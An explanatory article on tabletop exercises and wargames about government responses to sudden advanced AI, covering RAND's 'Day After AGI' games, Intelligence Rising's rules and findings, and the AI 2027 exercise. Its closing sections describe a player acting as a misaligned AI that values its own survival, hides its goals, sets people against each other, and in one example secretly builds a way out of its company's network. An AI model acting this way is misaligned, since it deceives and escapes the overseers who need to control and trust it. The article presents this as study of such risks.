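# Tabletop exercises and wargames on how governments would respond to sudden advanced AI

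## What these exercises are and why they are used

Tabletop exercises and wargames about advanced AI are structured role-plays in which officials, researchers and company staff decide how to respond to a sudden jump in what AI can do. Typically, about a dozen people play the US president's senior advisers, or the leaders of rival governments and AI companies. An organiser gives them news of a crisis, and they debate it, decide what to do, and learn what happens next. Researchers tried the format for AI in 2017, and its use has grown quickly since about 2024.

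One reason to run these exercises is that governments may have little warning of a sudden advance in AI. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train and test those models in-house before releasing them, so a large advance could happen inside one company well before the public or any government heard of it. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) expect states and the public to be forever catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI, unless they regulate the pace or invest in anticipating what comes next. Governments also have very little history to learn from. Officials who plan for floods can study earlier floods, but no government has yet handled a crisis as large as the ones in these exercises.

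Many of the scenarios centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Experts disagree about the details of the definition. In *Infinite Potential*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) contrast definitions based on matching people at every intellectual task with definitions based on how rapidly the AI could reach superhuman ability. Mitre and Predd say in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the threshold may be unknowable. This is a problem for planners, because there is no agreed way to tell when a plan that begins "when AGI arrives" should start.

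An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems sooner. This loop is the main reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities rather than steady progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, said in a forecast update on 10 November 2026 that it expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

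### The case for planning before the crisis

RAND argues for running such exercises because the effects of AGI could be very large and nobody can say in advance what form they will take. Smith and colleagues argue that the US government is therefore unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy ahead of time, and that policy will more probably evolve in response to crises and specific incidents. They take this from co-author Joel Predd's 2025 paper "Riding the Coming Wave", whose subtitle calls the need for contingency plans urgent. Even without knowing which crisis will come, a government can decide beforehand who will do what and build the tools they would need.

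*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) supports the point with recent history. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. In each case, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but mostly had no plan for the worst form those forces might take. These examples show that leaders can see a trend and still be unprepared for it, but they were picked because leaders were caught out, so they can't show how often a plan would have helped.

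Governments usually prepare for risks by ranking them by likelihood and impact and working down the list. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this doesn't work for AI because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. Their alternative doesn't require a forecast. For example, without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented cloud computers, a government can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. They rated 13 government capabilities against a library of such scenarios and judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, so the result is more an illustration than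 a measurement.

Plans can also fail. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew a list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and the list was skewed because 12 of them were about terrorism. These failures are a reason to rehearse many different crises rather than to give up rehearsing.

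A harder objection is that even an exercise that predicts events correctly may not affect how governments respond. Dougherty points out in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several pandemic games before COVID-19 anticipated both the events and the policy obstacles, but did not guide the response. Somebody has to turn what players learn into a playbook, a plan written before a crisis that says who does what. RAND tries to build in that step through its after-action reports, the organisers' written accounts of what players discussed and decided. These list the information players looked for, the capabilities they wished they had and the playbooks they thought somebody should write, but the organisers cannot ensure that anyone writes them.

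### What the players can change

Three kinds of work are loosely called "gaming out" AI, and they differ in how much participants can change the scenario. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next, though the game need not involve armed force. A scenario study has no players and describes one or more possible futures, which readers can agree or disagree with but not change.

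In a hypothetical exercise, a developer tells the White House that an unreleased model can now do the work of the company's research staff, and that someone has copied part of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight people play the president's advisers. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, presents the news and takes questions. After forty minutes, the advisers recommend ordering the company to stop training, and the president agrees.

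The next step is adjudication, which determines the result of a player's action by rules, dice or judgement. The facilitator thinks the legal authority for the order is doubtful, gives it a one-in-three chance of holding, and rolls a die. A one or a two would have stopped the training. The roll is a five, so the company's lawyers win a ten-day delay to the order. This completes one turn, in which the players received information, made a decision and learned its result. The next turn starts ten days later, when the training has finished.

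The same story could be run in other ways. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers might write the second turn beforehand, so that the training finishes whatever the advisers recommend. The players would then control only their own advice, because the purpose is to get them to discuss the problem. In a wargame, a second team would play the company and could comply, stall, or quietly move the work abroad. In a scenario study, the author would decide what the company does.

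Written scenarios are useful in several ways. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five futures for policymakers to plan against, including a plateau in capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* presents its recommendation as a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. But the author of a scenario also writes the opponents' moves. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic reason for involving other people, which is that no one, however rigorous their analysis, can list the things that would never occur to them.

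Organisers do not use the labels consistently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games by effort. The simplest, decision games, take an hour or two and often need no adjudication, because the players' choices don't affect the story. Full-scale wargames, at the other end, run for days and can take a year to plan. On that scale, RAND's two-hour AGI sessions are close to decision games. The organisers of Intelligence Rising, the best-documented AI game, call it a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame by the definition above because each team's actions change the world its rivals face.

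Adjudication also varies. A lone facilitator may decide what happens. Some designs use a matrix, a table for scoring an action against the resources behind it, and others use a "white cell", a group whose only role is to judge outcomes. The result depends more on the adjudicator's own beliefs about how the world works when the script and rules settle less. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) acknowledge this about their early games, in which players could attempt anything and the facilitator had to decide the outcome.

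### What a game can be for

Avin and colleagues list five conditions, collected from earlier writers, that make a problem suitable for role-play. The outcome should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the available choices should be unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. There should also be some conflict between the people deciding, and the changes ahead should be large, since an analyst can extrapolate small ones from past cases. A sudden AI advance plausibly meets all five.

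Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a 2020 review by Elizabeth Bartels that distinguishes four purposes for policy games. The invented case above could serve any of them. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it might evolve, so the organisers would note which facts the advisers asked for first. An alternative conditions game compares the decisions players make under different conditions. The organisers might tell one group who copied the weights and withhold this from another. An innovation game is a search for options outside the status quo, such as something between halting the company and leaving it alone. An evaluation game measures what players do against a standard of good conduct.

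RAND's AGI exercises are mostly exploratory. Smith and colleagues want to learn how the problem is structured and which factors matter, and they have some interest in finding new options. Evaluation looks hardest to do for AGI because it requires agreement on what a good decision would be.

All four of these purposes involve collecting data. Many games exist to teach instead, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues place Intelligence Rising mainly in that group, though they argue that its open-ended play also makes it useful for exploring futures. The distinction affects design. An article in War on the Rocks warns that organisations short of time reuse old games, which may be fine for educating players but could yield fewer new insights when innovation is the aim. An organiser who wants to compare groups, however, needs to reuse a game. RAND, for example, gave four different sets of players the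 same scenario, about a massive cyberattack. Even then, a game does not give an answer the way a calculation does. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, says that gaming is not a solution method and that a good game increases understanding. The Hoover Institution likewise values wargames for explaining the choices behind an outcome, not for predicting it.

### From nuclear crises to AGI

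Avin and colleagues trace serious wargaming to Prussia in the late 18th century, where it was used to teach military strategy. During the Cold War, wargames expanded from battles to political decisions. RAND ran political-military games in the 1950s, and by the 1960s analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes. In the same decade Herman Kahn, also at RAND, pioneered scenario analysis, which the oil company Shell later made famous by using it to respond to the 1973 oil crisis.

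RAND's current AGI series takes its name and format from a project that followed the Soviet collapse. The US Air Force wanted to know how Washington might respond to the spread of nuclear weapons, and *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the exercises RAND built for it. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear balance, then moved to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the day before" to ask what policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. More than 200 people from government, Congress, the military, research organisations and the press took part across four scenarios.

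Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with some players as the United States and others as a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might develop differently, making the groups' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching the players. RAND's AGI exercises make a similar choice. In the cyberattack scenario, every player is on the American side and the organisers decide everyone else's moves. This makes runs easier to compare but teaches little about how a rival would really react. Millot and colleagues claimed to have identified the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim to have produced statistics about them.

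In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on the computer networks that support power, banking and air traffic. This was closer to the AI problem because there was "as yet no base of experience" to draw on (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, *Strategic Information Warfare*, 1996). Over 170 people took part in successive versions between January and June. One lesson was that a government might not know who was attacking it, or even that an attack was under way. Players in RAND's AI exercises ran into the same difficulty thirty years later.

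The first AI strategy role-play took place in July 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explored the idea with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By 2020, Avin and colleagues had tested it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. A design workshop in 2019 gave the free-form game a fixed structure, and it became Intelligence Rising, in which teams playing states and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. Its three senior facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 for groups including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses.

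RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs the "Day After AGI" exercises, most of which cast players as the US president's national security advisers. In October 2025, it published its first after-action report in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Girven, also of RAND, introduced the report and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios and also runs a tabletop exercise in which players act out an intelligence explosion that begins inside one company.

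## How Intelligence Rising works and how governments fare in it

The organisers of Intelligence Rising have published an outline of its rules and a study of how dozens of groups played. In about four hours, players play through roughly a decade of AI progress, which can end in what the organisers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments usually fall behind, dealing with the harms of existing products while companies build the next generation. By the final turn, the American government often has no say over whether a company deploys its most powerful system.

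### Teams, powers and technologies

Two of the four teams are states, the United States and China. The other two are companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft from the United States and Tencent or Baidu from China. Most teams have two or three players. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, teammates had separate roles, such as president and secretary of defense, or chief executive and head of an AI lab. The designers included a wider range of roles in earlier games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor directly regulate it had very little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

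*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's rules slides for players, describes four scores that measure a team's strength. Teams use soft power to shape public opinion, attract researchers and pass laws. Hard power is military force, and cyber power is for hacking rivals and defending against them. The fourth score is budget, which teams can spend on strengthening the other three or on AI "talent", a separate number that represents each team's researchers, data and computing power.

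Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team gets two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. An action can be anything the players can describe, from a treaty to a break-in. Each team also assigns all its talent to research projects, openly or in secret. The facilitator then resolves every team's moves together and describes what happened.

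The designers limited policy actions to two per turn so that attention would be scarce, as it is for real leaders. A US presidential term lasts two turns, so a president gets four policy actions per term.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which earlier advances each new one depends on. In the online version, the subject of most of the published findings, the tree has two lanes, one for language and AI's understanding of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at each level unlocks new products and capabilities, which add to a team's scores. The fourth and highest level leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means, more narrowly, a system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that can together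 do the same range of work. Safety research is also on the tree and competes for the same talent.

New products also create "concerns", harms such as misinformation that last until some team spends effort on them. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between states both reduce global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. Everyone loses if stability reaches 0 or if any team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A team wins by developing such AI safely, or by keeping one of its four scores 3 points above the next highest team's for a full turn.

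The United States holds an election every two turns. The facilitator adjusts the odds for conditions such as the economy, civil unrest or foreign interference, then rolls a die for the result.

### One turn, with numbers

Facilitators resolve most actions with several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. In the 2020 rules, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. If one success is enough, a project with k dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^k. That is 33% with one die, 56% with two, 70% with three and 80% with four. Each extra unit of talent therefore raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

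In the second turn of a hypothetical game, global stability is at 7 and Alphabet has four units of talent. It puts three on a general language model and one on a safety project. The three dice for the model come up 1, 4 and 6, so Alphabet gets the model, a first-level technology that adds one unit of talent, bringing its total to five. The safety die comes up 3, and that project fails. The model also opens two options for later turns, a text-writing product that would add a point to Alphabet's budget and automated propaganda that would add a point of soft power.

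China has a cyber power of 5, against 3 for the next team. Its public action is a scholarship programme, and its secret action is to break into Alphabet's systems. The facilitator lets China roll three dice for the break-in. They come up 2, 2 and 5, so China now has a copy of the language model. The facilitator tells only the Chinese players. Tencent spends its turn recruiting. If China gains one more point of cyber power and no rival catches up, it will be one full turn from winning.

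An election is due, so the American team uses one action on a jobs programme that it hopes will help the president and the other on visas for AI researchers. It has no action left to address a misinformation concern from the first turn, and stability falls to 6. The facilitator decides that voters are unhappy enough for the president's party to need a roll of 4 or better to win, and rolls a 2, so the party loses. In the third turn, the same players will play a president from the other party. Alphabet will start that turn believing that nobody else has its model.

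A turn like this takes about half an hour, and a game has four to six of them.

### The final safety roll

When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe. Facilitators have differed in how they set the odds. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a roll is typically necessary even when all the teams have kept an agreement to wait until they can verify safety with very high confidence. The roll represents the chance that the safety methods themselves don't work.

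More than one team often reaches this point on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If each of n systems is independently safe with probability p, the chance that all are safe is p^n. The values of p below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Chance that one system is safe (illustrative) | All safe, 1 system | 2 systems | 3 systems | 4 systems |
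|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

When each system is very likely to be safe, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of systems. Four systems that are each 99% likely to be safe carry nearly four times the risk of one. For all four to have a 90% chance of being safe, each would need a chance of about 97.4%. A careful team also can't make up for a careless one. If one system has a 95% chance of being safe and a rushed rival's has a 60% chance, the chance that both are safe is 57%.

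The independence assumption matters a lot. Two developers who use the same safety method may well succeed or fail together, which would keep the chance that both succeed closer to p than to p². The same goes for a team that steals a rival's system and deploys the copy. Sharing safety research should still help overall, because it can raise p for everyone.

### Where the findings come from

The main evidence about how people play comes from a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which covers the 43 games played from 2020 to 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI risk or work on it, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups and usually had 8 to 12 players. Of these, seven were for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, seven for university courses, six for student groups,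 six for non-academic training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurers, and three for groups the study lists as "other".

Governments are not one of the study's client types, but some have played the game at some point. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has run Intelligence Rising since 2022, lists government AI policy teams among its clients in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Still, the published findings about governments mostly describe how students, researchers and company staff behaved when they played governments. Officials might do better because they know what tools they have, or worse because they know how slowly those tools work.

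The players knew about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the US, eight were fully remote, and the other seven were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. The people playing China's leaders were therefore mostly Europeans and Americans.

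The three facilitators sometimes worked together. Shahar Avin took part in 20 games, James Fox in 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher in 15. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the study. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, but they did this for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, so many games have no written account.

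The group drew its findings from these records and memories using a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting expert judgements that limits how much the experts influence each other. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led it. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms but not the others'. Each facilitator then separately listed what decision-makers need to know, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how their own views had changed. Finally, they put their answers on a virtual board, sorted them into clusters together and agreed on a name for each cluster.

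Answers to the question about recurring behaviour fell into twelve clusters. Four are about governments and companies: slow policy, races between companies, takeovers of companies, and US elections. Several others are about conflict, including espionage, rival national blocs, attacks by the losing side, and Taiwan. The rest include autonomous weapons, the hoarding of talent and computing power, and disruption to chip supplies.

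The facilitators wrote their lists separately, which was a sensible precaution, but they acknowledge that they had been exchanging lessons for years. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be. They also report most patterns as happening "often" or "in most games" and give few counts, so the study is good evidence that a behaviour recurs but weak evidence of how often.

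### Governments act late

In most games, the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan for. Players on government teams found it hard to think of effective regulations, so they tended to spend their actions on national advantage or on concerns already raised by existing products. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were trying to automate much of the workforce or build radically transformative AI. The global stability score typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, after eight years of game time. At that level, a few more neglected concerns or one serious clash could make everyone lose.

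The designers built the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early, which makes it unsurprising that governments fall behind. It is more interesting that players could have avoided this but seldom did. Even the policies they adopted in advance were often too weak to keep up with AI progress. Most players also didn't see how an early choice, such as letting companies keep their research secret, would limit what a government could do later.

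In some games, a government took strong safety measures in the first turns but then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way, and that it might take a serious accident to get their attention back. AI became the deciding issue for voters in a US presidential election in only a few games, and then only near the end.

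One possible explanation is that the players lacked ideas. The facilitators lean towards this view and say it is a reason for outside experts to start advising governments early. Another is that two actions a turn are too few for a government that also has a rival to watch and an election to win. A list of good policies would help with the first problem but not the second. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. Games that used it could have helped to show which explanation is right, but the study leaves them all out, so it can't show whether governments did any better with the policy tree.

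### Companies ask for safety and then deploy

When research is public, the companies almost always race each other. They hire each other's researchers and favour projects that increase their own research capacity. At the same time, they spend much of the negotiating period telling governments, including the rival country's, how important AI safety is. Sometimes they back this up by assigning talent to safety research or helping to set up a joint safety organisation.

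Near the end, companies close to radically transformative AI shift most of their talent into basic research to get there sooner. Then they hurry to complete the missing safety technologies and try to persuade governments or rivals to share the cost. The facilitators found that players generally had companies act less responsibly than either government, especially in the last turns. This might partly reflect what players believe about technology companies. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about but much less of what the head of an AI lab cares about.

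In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice to wait. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players already knew the arguments for caution, and some had been making them in character for hours.

A calculation suggests why waiting is unattractive. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent are both ready to deploy, each system is safe with probability p, and a team that waits gives up its chance to win. Alphabet values a safe world at 1 if it has won and at v if only Tencent has, and it values an unsafe world at 0. If Tencent deploys, Alphabet can expect p² from deploying too, because both systems must be safe, and p × v from waiting, because only Tencent's must be. Deploying looks better whenever p is greater than v. With an illustrative p of 90%, Alphabet would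 wait only if it thought Tencent's victory at least 90% as good as its own. Tencent can reason the same way, so both deploy, and the chance of a safe world falls from 90% with one deployment to 81% with two.

In this model, a team would be more willing to wait if it were less confident in its own system or expected the winner to treat it well. The model also assumes that waiting means losing. This is more accurate for the last turn of a four-hour game than for a company that could test its system for another three months, so the finding applies best to a developer that believes a rival is about to deploy.

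In some games, players did agree to pause before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, which gave them time to check safety. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe but may be less realistic. In nearly every game, at least one team advocated AI safety, sometimes out of the players' own convictions and perhaps sometimes to gain soft power. Players seemed willing to accept restraint while the most powerful systems were still some way off, but not once they had one ready to deploy.

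Players also kept pursuing more advanced AI before the game had formal victory conditions. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that players in almost all games put everything they could into it, even when they couldn't say what they would gain and earlier advances had already caused trouble. The designers added victory conditions later. These may well make the race worse, but they can't be the only reason for it.

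### Takeovers and partnerships

Governments often try to take control of the leading company towards the end of a game. This is easier for China because its government and company teams often sit at the same table from early on and plan their moves together, without being told to. A formal takeover therefore changes little, though it can still bring a large advantage. In one example, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead.

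An American government that attempts the same thing faces extra obstacles. The facilitator may require a roll against domestic stability to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's challenge in court. If the takeover had a 70% chance of success and the extra check a 50% chance, for example, the attempt would succeed 35% of the time. The facilitators added these obstacles because they judged that nationalisation would be harder in America, so the games can't confirm that judgement.

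Full nationalisation is rare on the American side. The usual result is a public-private partnership, in which the government protects the company with military force if necessary. In many of these partnerships, the company still makes the final decision about deployment. By this stage of the game, an American company may have as much AI research capacity as the government and as much money to spend on it, and it often wants favourable regulation in return for cooperating. The US team very rarely invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets federal agencies direct private companies for national security. The facilitators think this is because the companies have become too rich and influential by then.

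Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation is the most effective way to solve the coordination problem, particularly when combined with an international agreement. They recommend that the US government prepare the option now, with ample safeguards, so that a president could use it at very short notice. The games support preparing early, since late attempts often left the company in charge. They are weaker evidence that a nationalised project would be safer, because a takeover removes a domestic competitor but the government may still be racing a foreign rival.

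### Elections interrupt American policy

A game of four to six turns includes two or three US presidential elections. These take up a lot of the American team's time, and in the turn before a vote the team may use its policy actions solely to help the president or the president's party. If it does so once per term, it uses up two of its four actions for that term. The Chinese team doesn't have this problem, and the facilitators describe it as more predictable than the American team and typically more responsible about reducing extreme risks.

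When the US presidency changes hands, the new administration often breaks with the previous strategy, and other countries can no longer rely on American promises. This can be worse late in the game if AI has become a major political issue.

The facilitators also report that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the change was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements, and these games tended to end badly. The effect depended heavily on how players portrayed the new president, which varied widely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign of how uncertain a real Republican administration's behaviour would be. It could also mean that the players didn't know how to play a Republican. The facilitators observed that even US citizens were not good at switching between presidents of different parties. Most players were relatively young, educated and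 well-off people in Europe and North America, and the study does not record their politics.

Timing is also a problem because 39 of the 43 games took place after Joe Biden became president. If those games opened with the president of the day, the first change of party had to be from a Democrat to a Republican. The study reports no comparable finding for changes in the opposite direction, so it can't separate the effect of a Republican president from the effect of any president who inherits an opponent's agreements. The more general finding, that elections interrupt long-term policy, doesn't depend on how accurately players portrayed Republicans.

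In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that races in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the same thing was now happening in reality. He also said he wanted to run the game for people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. Playing it with Republican officials would be a good test of the partisan finding.

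### Newer versions and what players learn

The game has continued to change since the study period. By March 2025, according to Axios, the company teams could be OpenAI and DeepSeek, with Google or another company added if there were enough players. This partly fixes a weakness the designers had admitted, that their companies were all established giants while startups were producing many of the best systems. A standard game still takes four to five hours and a shortened one about three. Gruetzemacher said that attempts to shorten it further had failed.

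By April 2024, groups had played Intelligence Rising about 50 times, including some games that the study does not cover, according to the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay. The charity had run more than 20 of these since its founding in November 2022. Two were "high-stakes" games, run with an AI consultancy to bring together people from industry, government and civil society. The charity had also begun to train more facilitators, which should eventually make the results depend less on three people's view of the world. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, still lists Intelligence Rising as the charity's main activity and records spending of about £220,000 in the year to April 2025. The charity has since developed Science 2030, a separate role-play about the next five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* announces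 a session on it with speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

The game is mainly for teaching, and its facilitators believe that players learn from it. They say that it can greatly change players' beliefs, and that a few hours of play can make dramatic change from AI seem like a normal subject for a professional discussion. Players also come to see how other people's goals can defeat a good plan, and how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. During a game, their worries usually shift from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks. Many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future.

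The facilitators present these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. Changes in players' beliefs also need careful interpretation, because the designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude it might come sooner than they had thought. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected. Players who left with shorter timelines may have been right, but they based them on an assumption in the game's rules.

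Better evidence would come from comparing players before and after a game. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the team surveys participants at both points and observes them during play. In their October 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, who helped develop the game's online version, and others. The final version of the study, published in February 2025, still described the results as forthcoming. Technology Strategy Roleplay had also reported that it was preparing a paper on whether the game changes players' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Behaviour is the hardest of these to measure, because a survey taken just after the game can't show what an official or executive will do in a real crisis years later.

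## Playing out an intelligence explosion inside one company

Intelligence Rising covers about ten years of AI progress in an afternoon. The four-hour exercise described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page focuses instead on the months in which AI systems take over AI research at one leading company. One of the 8 to 14 players acts as those AI systems, whose goals may or may not be the ones the company intended.

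### Starting in April 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems speed up its own research until they are better than people at everything. The exercise joins that story in April 2027. OpenBrain has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that codes better than the best human programmers, and China has stolen its weights. OpenBrain and China are now both using it to do AI research much faster.

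Players act as the US president and White House staff, the Chinese leadership and the leading AI companies. Some sessions also have a player for Europe and one for the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on AI's dangers. The public has a smaller part. In one session the organisers tracked whether ordinary people had access to the most advanced AI, but this made little difference to the outcome. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

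The AI Futures Project chose this starting point because it is the last moment in the story that the group considers anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated its research engineers. It also doubts that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. It expects governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

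The game treats these debatable forecasts as fixed facts. In every session, the American government starts late and the model weights have already been stolen, so the sessions can't show whether a better-prepared government would have acted sooner or kept the weights safe. The game is also set after the period for which the forecast is strongest. *AI 2027* largely extends existing trends to describe 2025 and 2026, and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that, when AI begins to speed up AI research.

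### How time and AI progress advance

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler describes playing in one session. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game. AI abilities improved at the pace forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario, but players could try to change who controlled the AI and what it was used for.

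That speed comes from AI's help with research, which *AI 2027* measures with an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without that help. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027.

The multiplier speeds up only algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which smarter researchers don't directly speed up. With a multiplier of m, total progress is therefore about (m + 1)/2 times as fast. In a three-month round, a multiplier of 3 produces nine months of algorithmic progress but only about six months of overall progress. A multiplier of 10 produces about sixteen months of overall progress in the same round.

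The acceleration can't continue forever. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after another five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times as fast would reach the same point in about 18 to 37 days. A government that waited for the pace to slow might not wait long, but the AI could already be superhuman by then.

In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything during 2027. The scenario describes this pace as roughly a median guess that could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At three months a round, one year gives a president four rounds to act. Five years would give twenty, and ten weeks would be over before the first round ended. A president who fails in four rounds might do well with twenty, so the results apply mainly to a fast intelligence explosion.

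The facilitator still has to decide whether players' plans work. Judging an original plan quickly is difficult, especially when it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. One participant in a game that lasted more than six hours felt that the facilitator's limited time for these judgements had constrained the game, and thought that a different, 90-minute AI role-play had taught about as much.

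### The player who acts as the AI

A dozen people took part in Adler's session. Adler played the AI, others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and a single person played the whole AI safety community.

The AI player first rolled dice to determine what the AI valued. Adler and the game's designers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, so the first very powerful ones might share human values or might be misaligned, meaning they pursue something else. Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. In a later session, the possible goals included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones.

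Intelligence Rising handles the same uncertainty with a roll at the end, when a team deploys its system and learns whether it is safe. Here the roll comes at the beginning, and a person then works out how an AI with those goals would behave. This lets the other players test the AI, restrict it, bargain with it or shut it down. It also gives the AI time to hide its goals, make itself useful and turn the humans against each other before anyone realises there is a problem.

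The dice also affect how often games end badly. Suppose half of all games have a misaligned AI, and players fail to stop it in 60% of those. The AI then takes over in 30% of games. If the designers changed the odds so that only one game in six had a misaligned AI, the figure would fall to 10% even if everybody played as before. The number of AI takeovers would therefore partly reflect the designers' opinion of how likely misalignment is. How often players detected a misaligned AI, and how long they took, would be more informative.

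Adler also points out that a human can't plan as well as a superintelligence, which probably makes the AI in the game easier to beat than a real one would be. But a facilitator who believes that superhuman AI will be extremely persuasive may let its mediocre plans succeed, which would make it harder to beat. Nobody knows which error is larger. A participant in another session wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

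### What a president might know, and when

A hypothetical session shows why the government often struggles. The dice produce an AI like Adler's. In the first round, the company truthfully tells the president that its research is going three times as fast as before and that the AI has passed its safety tests. The president also knows about the Chinese theft and spends the round on better security and a cyberattack against the Chinese project. Meanwhile, the AI player has privately told the facilitator that it is building a hidden way out of the company's network.

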